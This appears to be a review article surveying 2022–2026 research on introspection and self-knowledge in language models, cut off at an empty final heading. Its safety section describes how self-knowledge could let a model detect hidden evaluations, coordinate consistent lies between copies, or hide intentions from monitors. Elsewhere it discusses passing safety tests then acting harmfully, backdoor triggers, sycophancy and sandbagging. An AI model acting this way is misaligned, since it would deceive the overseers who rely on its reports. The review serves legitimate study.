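# Research on Self-Knowledge and Introspection in Language Models since 2024

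## From situational awareness to introspection

A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). It usually answers questions about itself as fluently as questions about anything else. Researchers who study self-knowledge in language models ask whether these answers, called self-reports, are correct, and where the correct ones come from. Much of the early work concerned facts that a model might know about itself in the same way it knows the capital of France, such as its name, its developer, or whether someone is testing it. Since 2024, researchers have turned to the narrower question of whether a model can learn something about itself from its own internal states. They call this introspection, though they disagree about what else the term should require.

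### Situational awareness

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives examples such as knowing what kind of language model it is, whether it is in training, testing or deployment, and whether humans are overseeing it. The definition in the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) also requires the model to draw inferences about its situation and act on them.

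In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) warned that a model with situational awareness could score well on pre-release safety tests and then take harmful actions once deployed. They also thought this awareness might emerge unplanned as models grew. To help predict this, they studied a component they named out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses information from its training that does not appear in the prompt. Their models could pass a test after training only on a description of it, with no worked examples.

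Laine and colleagues introduced a benchmark for situational awareness, the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), in the 2024 paper *Me, Myself, and AI*. According to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs*, it contains over 13,000 questions in seven task categories and tests models through both question answering and instruction following. One category deals with introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) summarises the results for models of the time as above chance but far from human level.

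A model can answer such questions correctly without any access to its own workings. Binder and colleagues discuss the sentence "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI". It is true when GPT-4o produces it, but OpenAI probably put the fact into the training data or the prompt, and a different model given the same data would produce the same sentence. Many models can work out that "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6", even though the sentence looks like a report on what the model would output. The statement "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" is harder to classify. It might rest on something internal if the training data contained no corrections of the model's arithmetic, but if there were many, another model could draw the same conclusion from them.

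The wording of a self-report does not reveal its origin, and the training data are too vast and mixed to search for it in practice. These data also contain many people's descriptions of their own minds. As *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a model can draw on these descriptions to make claims about its mental states without basing them on any internal examination.

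### Whether models know what they know

A model's ability to tell which questions it will answer correctly is a kind of self-knowledge that is easier to check. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied this at the AI company Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using models of up to 52 billion parameters, small by later standards. They measured calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a model assigns to answers match how often those answers are right. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% chance of being right are right. The larger models came close to this on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made both their accuracy and their calibration worse.

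Kadavath and colleagues then had the models judge their own answers. A model would answer a question, see its answer again as a "proposed answer", and assign a probability that it was true, which they called P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities clustered uninformatively near 50%. When the prompt included examples and several of the model's other attempts for comparison, the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. But P(True) concerns a fact about the world, whether an answer is correct. Although the model wrote the answer, it has no explicit way to tell its own words from text that someone else supplied.

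A second measure, P(IK), for "I know", is closer to self-knowledge. The model sees only the question and gives the probability that it would answer correctly. To train it, the researchers sampled 30 of its answers to each trivia question and labeled the question according to the results. A question with 20 right answers entered the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The scores were well calibrated on new trivia questions. On other kinds of task they were still somewhat informative but often poorly calibrated, and the models mostly underestimated themselves. The scores also responded sensibly to context. P(IK) was 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and it rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

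Kadavath and colleagues recognized that a model could do well at P(IK) by learning which questions are hard in general, without knowing anything about itself. To test this, they compared two models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training data, on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. On the questions only A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the questions only B got right, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. Each model's average was therefore about six percentage points higher on the questions only it got right than on those only the other got right.

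That effect is small, and a further check gave a mixed result. When the researchers trained both models to predict A's record, B did as well as A; when they trained both to predict B's record, B had a modest advantage. The study's design has mattered more than its numbers, since Binder and colleagues made the same design their central method two years later, comparing a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it.

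### Fine-tuning, adapters and activations

One of the standard ways the later experiments change models is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Training adjusts a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Fine-tuning adjusts them slightly until the output resembles the new examples. The P(IK) training above was fine-tuning on a model's own record of right and wrong answers.

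Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power and memory. The researcher keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, called the adapter. The model then multiplies by W + BA instead of the original weight matrix W, where B and A are much thinner matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A, with a shared inner dimension of 8, together hold about 65,500. Because the adapter is separate, a researcher can also compare the model's behaviour with and without it.

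Activations are the numbers that a model computes while it processes a text. They depend on the text, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next. The model computes them in a stack of layers, each of which receives a long list of numbers for every token and passes on an altered list. Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the text, such as whether its sentiment is positive, from the activations at one layer.

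Researchers can also alter a model's activations from outside by adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model's output in one direction. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) describes the usual method. Researchers run the model on a prompt related to a concept, such as bread, and on a neutral prompt, then subtract the second set of activations from the first: v = a(concept) − a(baseline). While the model works on some other text, they replace the activations h at a chosen layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength. The model then tends to talk about bread, though its output often turns to nonsense if α is too large. This method is useful for studying introspection because the experimenter knows exactly what has changed inside the model and can ask the model about it.

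### Two standards for introspection

Philosophers use the term privileged access for a way of knowing one's own mind that is not open to others. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) illustrates it with hunger. You know that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from your face, your words or a physiological measurement. Many traditional accounts treat privileged access as the defining feature of introspection. A rival tradition in philosophy and psychology holds that people infer their own states much as they infer those of others, by applying the same theory of mind to their own behaviour.

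Comșa and Shanahan side with the rival tradition, at least for machines. Under their "lightweight" definition, a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The definition does not require the model to know itself better than an outside observer could.

The causal condition still excludes many self-reports. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process, it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. They conclude that the model was imitating how human writers describe their work, and that its actual processing did not cause the description in the relevant sense.

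Their positive example is sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Before each token, the model computes a score for every token it might produce next. A token with score z then gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If only two tokens were possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the model would pick the higher-scoring one about 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, about 73% at 1.0, and about 66% at 1.5. Text therefore becomes less predictable as the temperature rises.

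Temperature has no close human analogue, so a model has no human reports of it in its training data to imitate. The user also sets it for each conversation, so a model cannot have memorised the value. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually replied that it did not have one. They had more success when they told it to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". This satisfies the lightweight definition because the temperature shaped the sentence and the model reasoned from the sentence to its report. Comșa and Shanahan did not measure how often the answers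 were right, and they acknowledge that some were wrong.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that this definition is too broad. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, then shows him the thermometer when he wakes and asks whether he has a fever. His answer is accurate and caused by his bodily state, but few would call it introspection. They propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that an outsider without inside knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. The process need not be infallible. A model that guesses its sampling temperature from the style of a sentence it wrote does not qualify, because anyone could prompt the model and make the same guess. A model that could read the value from its internal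 configuration would qualify if an outsider needed a probe that took more computation to find it.

Song and colleagues also tested the models' temperature reports, using GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models. Each model wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*) at 21 temperatures between 0 and 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the true setting. In a further test, models judged their own sentences no more accurately than other models did, and neither did better than chance.

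The results with "crazy" and factual sentences are the stronger evidence against using temperature as an example of introspection. Comșa and Shanahan's lightweight definition requires accuracy as well as causation, and reports that follow an adjective in the prompt are not reliably accurate, so temperature looks like a poor example even by that definition. The comparison between models is harder to interpret, because models that perform equally when they are all guessing might still differ on tasks they can do. Temperature is a poor test of privileged access in any case, because it acts on the scores after the network has computed them, and the model can detect its effect only in the text already written, which everyone else can read too.

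The remaining dispute is largely about what a definition of introspection is for. Comșa and Shanahan want a concept that applies to both humans and machines without assuming consciousness or some direct inner view. If human introspection is partly inference from one's own behaviour, they can fairly ask why a model should meet a higher standard. Song and colleagues want to know when asking a model about itself reveals more than examining it from outside. Later experimenters have mostly taken up this second question, in varying forms. Aoki and colleagues, for instance, count access as privileged when a model can reliably recover information because its internal states encode it, but an observer who sees only the input and output text cannot. Some researchers also require a second-order representation, an internal state that represents another of the model's internal states. *Interventional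 Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) still describes it as a matter of debate whether language models have privileged access at all.

### Why safety researchers care

Binder and colleagues suggest that if a model's self-reports were trustworthy, an auditor could ask it about its beliefs and goals, or about how it would act in unusual situations, instead of painstakingly analysing its internal workings. This would be most useful for dispositions that developers did not intend and could not easily have foreseen from the training data. Their example is the vindictive "Sydney" persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

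The same knowledge could help a model evade oversight. A model that understands in detail what it knows and how it tends to behave might work out how its developer evaluates it, even if the developer has tried to hide this. Two copies of a model, questioned separately, might each reason about what the other would say and so tell consistent lies, which would weaken supervision that relies on comparing answers. Aoki and colleagues add that a model able to control its internal states, as well as report them, could hide unsafe intentions from monitors that read its written reasoning or activations.

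Privileged access also makes self-reports hard to verify. An auditor gains most from asking a model about things that are hard to discover by outside methods, but those answers are also hard to check. Binder and colleagues expect that developers would have to train models to answer checkable questions about themselves, and then rely on the accuracy carrying over to questions that can't be checked.

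## Models trained to predict their own behaviour, from October 2024

In October 2024, Binder and colleagues turned the comparison that Kadavath and colleagues had tried on two models into a general test of introspection. They define a model as knowing a fact about itself through introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the same question and the original model's training data, does not. This definition rules out the training data, and anything another model could infer from them, as the source of the fact, but does not specify how the model learns it.

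### Self-prediction and cross-prediction

The facts in this study are about what a model would write in reply to a given prompt. For example, the researchers ask a model to suppose that it had to complete the sentence "Near the summits of Mount", and to give the second character of its response. If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They find out what it would write by giving it the plain prompt in a separate conversation. They ask for a property of the response because a model could produce the response itself by ignoring the hypothetical and completing the sentence. The model must answer without writing out any reasoning.

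Without special training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as they would have by always giving the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. The training prompts came from six datasets, including unfinished Wikipedia sentences, sequences of countries and business decisions with a wealth-seeking option. The test prompts came from six others, including sequences of animals and unfinished stories. Models had to predict the same properties of their responses in both, so a model that had learned to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions now had to predict the second character of the animal it would name. GPT-4o's accuracy on the test datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Some of that rise may have come from the model being more willing to answer, since models without the fine-tuning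 refused about half of the hypothetical questions and the researchers counted refusals as errors.

A model could also improve just by learning patterns in the examples, so the researchers tested whether that was enough by training other models on the same examples. Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model overall, reached only 31.8% after training on Llama's behaviour. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. GPT-3.5 was the exception, with an advantage of less than one percentage point. More training data didn't close the gap either, since a separate analysis found that GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at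 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

### Calibration and changed behaviour

Two further experiments tested whether the models had learned more than the examples contained. In one, Binder and colleagues examined whether a model knows how likely its different answers are. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If its self-predictions are calibrated, it will predict that the second character of its answer is "a" 70% of the time, for "cat" and "bat" combined, and "e" 30% of the time.

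The training examples recorded only the model's most likely answer to each prompt, not these probabilities. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each of 1,000 new prompts and measured the average gap between the predicted and actual probabilities. For the second character of Llama's animals, self-prediction training cut the gap from 23.0 to 8.7, while cross-prediction training cut it only to 21.3. But Llama showed no clear advantage in calibration on two of the four properties tested, including whether its choice would fit an ethical stance.

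In the other experiment, the researchers changed a model's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself. They fine-tuned the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 answers written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These were all direct answers to prompts, with no hypothetical questions. For example, if a model used to continue a list of countries with "Somalia" and now continues it with "China", its prediction for the second character should change from "o" to "h". On prompts where the behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

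A model relying on a memorised record of its old answers would have predicted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. But the hypothetical question contains the original prompt, so the new training may have changed how GPT-4o continues a list of countries wherever one appears, including inside a question about itself. That would be enough to shift its predictions towards its new behaviour, and it is close to the mechanism the researchers propose.

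### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues call their proposed mechanism self-simulation. In their account, when the model reads the question about Mount Fuji, some of its layers compute the word it would have written, "Fuji", and later layers extract the "u" without the model writing the full word. Based on the calibration results, they think the model may simulate several possible answers with their probabilities. They did not examine the models' activations to check any of this.

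Even after training, most models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a main character in their story, or the length of their response. Self-simulation would explain these failures, because a model can perhaps work out one word internally, but a whole review is too long to produce before the first token of the answer.

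For some properties, a model predicted its own behaviour no better than another model did. For example, models often switch away from a correct answer when a user asks "Are you sure?", a form of sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Llama learned to predict its own switches with 74.5% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, but GPT-4o learned to predict them with 76.5% accuracy. Predicting these switches would be more useful to an auditor than predicting the second letter of an animal's name.

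The training also failed to carry over to other tests of self-knowledge. GPT-4o scored 0.47 on the Situational Awareness Dataset before self-prediction training and 0.48 after. Its score on one task rose from 0.26 to 0.41, but that task closely resembles the training because models must predict their own tokens. The training also did not clearly improve the model's ability to coordinate with copies of itself or to underperform deliberately on tests.

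Even the successes would probably not meet the stricter standard for introspection described earlier, which compares the model with an outsider who uses no more computation. An outsider can run the model on the plain prompt with about the same amount of computation and read the second character of its output. Binder and colleagues make a similar point when they acknowledge that their tasks have no practical use.

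### The argument over similarity between models

Llama and GPT-4o differ in training data, design and phrasing. Llama might therefore predict its own replies better than GPT-4o can just because its predictions and replies draw on the same learned associations. This advantage wouldn't require any special access to its own states. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argued that a fair test compares a model with another whose internal knowledge is almost the same.

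In March 2025 they reported tests of 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. Some were unrelated, while others differed only in the random numbers from which their training had started. The researchers chose subjects on which they could measure a model's knowledge directly. For grammar, they took pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and computed how strongly a model prefers one to the other:

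D = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

Here P is the probability the model assigns to the whole sentence. If the correct sentence is eight times as probable as the incorrect one, D is about 2.1. The researchers then asked the model which sentence was better English and calculated a second score, M, from the probabilities it gave to the answers "1" and "2".

If a model can introspect on its knowledge of grammar, its stated preferences (M) should correlate more strongly with the preferences measured from its own probabilities (D) than with the D of a near-twin. Song and colleagues computed the correlation between M and D for every pairing of models, including each model with itself, focusing on 294 sentence pairs that produced some disagreement. The models did well by both methods, but the two methods often disagreed on individual items, and the correlation within a single model never exceeded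 0.25. A model's M matched its own D no better than it matched the D of its near-twins or other members of its family. The correlation with unrelated models was about 0.03 lower, a difference explained by the models' general similarity.

The researchers repeated the test with a simpler task, choosing which of two words should continue a text. The texts came from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random sequences of words. The last two have no correct continuation, so a model's individual preferences have more room to show. Again, no model had a greater advantage on itself than similarity predicted, and the result held among the largest models alone.

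These results do not directly refute the earlier study, because Song and colleagues did not train their models to report on themselves. Binder and colleagues also found little self-prediction before training. A model may have usable information about its own outputs but need training to report it. The comparison with near-twins is also limited, because models that differed only in their random starting numbers had hardly distinguishable probabilities. A model with perfect access to its own preferences would therefore have described its twin's almost as well. Song and colleagues acknowledge that another setting might produce a positive result.

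Their objection to the earlier design still holds, because Binder and colleagues gave the competing models the same examples but did not otherwise control for how similar the models were. A more decisive experiment would train a model very similar to Llama on Llama's behaviour, then test whether Llama still predicted its own behaviour better on prompts where the two respond differently.

The choice of prompts matters because similarity between models can hide a model's advantage in predicting itself as well as create one. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions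 and 75% of mathematical ones, so activations that predicted one model's success also predicted the other's well. When the researchers counted only questions on which the models differed, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics. This shows that some activations carry information specific to one model, but not that the model can report it, since the researchers used probes and did not ask the models about themselves.

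### A positive result without training

In March 2026, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) reported a more favourable result for models not trained to predict themselves. *Me, Myself, and π* tested 11 such models on 796 items. One task was to give a particular word of the model's future answer, such as the third. In another, the model saw a text it had written and had to pick the prompt that produced it from several paraphrases. In a third, the model wrote clues to a secret word, which a fresh copy of the model then had to guess. On average, models did better on tasks about themselves than other models did on the same tasks (p = 0.021).

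This is weaker evidence for introspection than the cross-prediction results. The competing models had no training on the behaviour they had to predict, and the researchers did not control for similarity. All the models scored above 90% in the clue game, so it barely distinguished them. Naphade and colleagues also describe the word task inconsistently, giving the positions as one to ten in one place and one to three in another.

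They place particular weight on a fourth task, which uses 196 ethical dilemmas on which a panel of three models had disagreed. Two of those models were among the 11 tested. The researchers estimated how often a model would choose each option after reasoning step by step, then asked it to forecast those probabilities without reasoning. They also asked for its immediate view of the dilemma. GPT-5.2's forecast was much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate view was. The researchers concluded that the model has access to its long-term behaviour before it reasons.

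The measure they used leaves room for a simpler explanation. For reasoned choices p and a forecast q, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and it penalises overconfidence heavily. Suppose a model chooses option A 70% of the time after reasoning. If its immediate answer gives A a 99% chance, the divergence is about 0.78, but if it gives an uninformative 50%, the divergence is only about 0.08. A model that gave less confident answers when asked to imagine a long deliberation would therefore score better, even if it had no self-knowledge.

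Naphade and colleagues examined the internals of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, and their findings fit that explanation at least as well as their own. When asked for a forecast, the model spread its attention more evenly over the text of the dilemma, which they suggest leads to a broader analysis. Considering the dilemma more carefully would help the model predict a careful answer, but it wouldn't require any knowledge of the model's own tendencies.

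### Asking models how they usually behave

Most questions an auditor would want to ask are about a model's general tendencies, such as how often it lies under pressure. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, preprint, September 2026) studied models' knowledge of their own tendencies on nine evaluations, which covered sycophancy, demographic bias, lying under pressure, cheating for a higher score and several kinds of misconduct by models acting as agents. It tested six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It tested each frontier model both with and without reasoning, which made 12 model entries in total.

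The researchers measured how often each model showed a behaviour in different conditions and asked it to predict those rates. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition was an academic subject, and the rate was how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. When Llama 3.3 70B had only a description of the situation, it predicted 0% for every subject, so its predictions did not show where it was more likely to yield.

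They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted the tested model's behaviour. The table gives the average correlations between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is no relationship.

| What the models saw | The model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
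|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Seeing the exact questions helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error. The +0.35 figure comes from averaging several models' answers, which removes some of their individual errors, so a fairer comparison scores each model's answers separately against every model's behaviour. In that comparison, the answers correlated at +0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at +0.25 with that of other models.

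Such a result would mean little if all the models behaved alike, so Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour was specific to it. They used the formula 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the others, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r were 0.8 and c were 0.9, about 21% of the variation would be specific to the model. The estimates ranged from about 4% for accuracy on academic subjects, where models did poorly on the same subjects, to about 97% for agents' violations of company policy.

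Naming the model in the question did change its answers, mostly in its own favour. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted a rate about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. They also rated themselves higher on academic accuracy. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is more tentative than their main comparisons, which they specified in advance.

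Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller models at predicting their own behaviour. On the four evaluations suitable for comparison, predictions made from the exact questions correlated with behaviour at +0.36 for frontier models and +0.32 for smaller ones. The data do not rule out a modest improvement, but the observed gains also appeared in answers about AI agents in general.

Blandfort and Pawar later used the same kind of training as Binder and colleagues, with 30,000 examples. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in predicting properties of its individual responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and a Qwen model's rose from 34.2% to 70.2%. This confirms that models can learn to predict themselves, but it does not test whether they would do so better than another model trained on their behaviour. The training barely improved the models' knowledge of their general tendencies. For Llama, the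 correlation between self-reported and measured rates went from +0.18 to +0.19.

Training models directly on the measured rates of their own behaviour improved their self-predictions, but mostly on material similar to the training data. The training also changed the behaviour being predicted, so a model's new self-description partly described the model as it was before training.

Blandfort and Pawar offer a tentative explanation that fits well with self-simulation. A model has to compute its next word to answer a prompt, and training can teach it to report something about that word because it is already represented in the model's activations. No single computation represents how often the model behaves a certain way across hundreds of situations, so there may be nothing comparable for it to report. The researchers studied only the models' inputs and outputs, but they suggest testing the explanation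 by training a probe to detect these rates in a model's activations.

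## Models that describe behaviours they were trained into, from January 2025

Models can sometimes describe a tendency that researchers have just trained into them, though they may have little knowledge of the tendencies they already had. In *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of one consistent behaviour, such as taking risks, and then asked the models to describe themselves. According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), the descriptions were significantly accurate, although the training examples never named the behaviour and the prompts gave no hint of it. Betley and colleagues called this ability behavioural self-awareness. It is a form of out-of-context reasoning, because the model must use information from its training that is absent from the prompt.

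### Lotteries, insecure code and a word game

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models and printed sample questions from each. In the lottery experiment, a model learns from examples to prefer, say, a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one. The researchers then ask whether it prefers risk or safety, or have it rate its willingness to take risks from 0 to 100. They also tell it that they have fine-tuned it to choose between lotteries in a particular way, and ask it which way.

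In the second experiment, the model learns to write code with security flaws, and the questions include "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The third uses a game called Make Me Say, in which the model tries to get a user to say a target word, such as "ring", without saying it first or making its aim obvious. The user doesn't know that a game is under way. Afterwards the researchers ask the model which of ten listed words it wants the user to say, or ask for the title of a film that contains the word.

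Scores from the three experiments are not directly comparable. A model that guesses between "risk" and "safety" will be right half the time, but it would almost never name a film with "ring" in the title by chance.

### How small a change is enough

Bozoukov and colleagues tested how little they could change a model and still get accurate self-descriptions. They compared a LoRA adapter on every layer with a rank-1 adapter on a single layer. In a rank-1 adapter, the matrices B and A share an inner dimension of one, the smallest possible.

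They also tried two kinds of steering vectors. The first kind was the main direction in which an adapter shifted the model's activations. They trained the second kind directly on the fine-tuning examples. The table gives the share of answers they classified as self-aware.

| Change to the model | Lotteries | Insecure code | Word game, "ring" | Word game, "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter on all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
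| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Steering vector extracted from an adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Steering vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The smaller changes did nearly as well as the full adapter, except in the word game, where they did somewhat worse. A rank-1 adapter works much like a steering vector, so it makes sense that a steering vector can replace it. For an input x, the adapter adds B(Ax) to the layer's output. With an inner dimension of one, Ax is a single number, so the adapter always adds the same list of numbers, B, at a strength that depends on the text. A steering vector also adds the same list of numbers each time, but at a fixed strength.

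The researchers then trained two copies of one model, one on lotteries and one on insecure code, and compared the resulting vectors. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, lay between −0.27 and 0.19. When the researchers applied a vector from one task to the other, only 10–22% of answers counted as self-aware. They suggest that the models may be adopting separate "self-aware personas" rather than having a unified awareness of themselves.

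The low similarities alone are weak evidence for this, because *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that even repeated training runs on the same task could produce quite dissimilar vectors. The failure to transfer is better evidence that each vector is specific to its behaviour. But there is no reason to expect a vector that makes a model take risks to also make it call its code insecure, however self-description works. The unmodified model could still have one general ability to report on whichever vector is present.

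### Whether one push explains both effects

Wang and colleagues had already studied the lottery task in July 2025, using Google's Gemma 3 12B. They recorded what a single-layer adapter added to the model's activations on a training example and on a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions lay along almost the same line in both cases, so the adapter had in effect become a steering vector, active even on text unrelated to lotteries. Models with steering vectors trained from scratch described themselves accurately at least as often as models with adapters.

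They propose a "fuzzy hypothesis" that the original model already represents general concepts, such as risk, and uses them in many kinds of task. Fine-tuning would then find the direction for one of these concepts and push the activations along it, affecting every task that uses the concept. For a model that had learned to play safe, they checked which words the adapter's direction favoured most. The top ten included "cautious", several words in other languages for reducing or lowering, and the seemingly unrelated "clarinet".

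On this account, a push towards caution makes the model both take the certain reward and answer "safety" when asked what it prefers. The model doesn't have to detect the push or examine its own choices. Plunkett and colleagues also allow for this possibility, saying the reports show either introspective access or, at minimum, that training a model to seek risk also trained it to describe itself as risk-seeking.

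*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, takes the opposite view. Lindsey writes that Betley and colleagues' result requires models to use privileged access to their own internals. He also argues from the steering-vector finding that if a model can describe a tendency that exists only as a vector added to its activations, its self-awareness probably derives at least in part from an introspective mechanism.

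Lindsey is right that the information must come from inside the model, since nothing in the prompt reveals it. But he also requires the model to recognise something about its state before speaking. If a researcher steers a model to say "love" and it completes "I am thinking about" with that word, Lindsey does not count this as introspective awareness, because that recognition may be missing. A model that answers "risk" because a vector makes that word more likely would fail for the same reason. The lottery results do not show that the models recognise anything about their state before answering.

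One way to test whether the altered model's answer about itself is self-knowledge would be to ask it about others. If it also said that most people, or most AI systems, preferred risk, the answer would not be self-knowledge. The sample questions that Bozoukov and colleagues print are all about the model itself.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that a model can learn a behaviour without becoming able to describe it. They trained models to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger, a behaviour known as a backdoor. The models did this almost perfectly on new examples, but they were worse at reporting that they had a backdoor than both the original model and Betley and colleagues' models. Preliminary evidence suggests that the steering vector worked here by changing how the model attended to the trigger. It may not have pushed the model generally towards a concept like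 "risk" that the model could describe.

This may also explain why models can describe these new behaviours but showed little knowledge of their ordinary tendencies in Blandfort and Pawar's tests. Fine-tuning on one consistent behaviour can create a single direction that is active on almost any prompt, including a question about the model itself, while an ordinary tendency may have no such direction.

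### Reporting the weights behind a choice

A push towards "risk" could not easily explain a model that reports several numerical preferences at once. Plunkett and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chooses between flats that differ in five attributes, including floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute has a random weight, ω, between −100 and +100, and the character picks the option with the higher score:

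score = ω₁a₁ + ω₂a₂ + ω₃a₃ + ω₄a₄ + ω₅a₅

Here a₁ to a₅ are the option's attributes on a common scale. If Macbeth's weights are +80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, he will choose a small flat with high ceilings over an otherwise identical large one with low ceilings.

The models trained on 50 choices by each character, without seeing the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then had them make new choices as each character, and used these to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The reported and learned weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the original models answered the same questions, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge of what people like in a flat can't explain the result.

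The researchers next trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They also rose for new characters whose preferences the researchers had not set, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is some evidence that the training taught a more general skill. But the new characters' preferences were not random, so an outsider with common sense could also have guessed some of them.

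Plunkett and colleagues say that they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Fine-tuning on the choices may also have taught the models to state the weights. In that case, as Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel put it in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), the reports would reflect stored self-knowledge and not real-time monitoring. This explanation is more plausible because the models made choices on behalf of characters. A model might learn that Macbeth likes high ceilings much as it learns other facts about him, then use that fact both to choose for him and to answer questions about his preferences.

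The models' mistakes could help separate these explanations. Neither model learned the assigned weights perfectly, and both trained on the same choices. If GPT-4o's reports matched its own errors better than GPT-4o-mini's, the reports would contain information specific to GPT-4o that was not in the training examples.

### Introspection adapters

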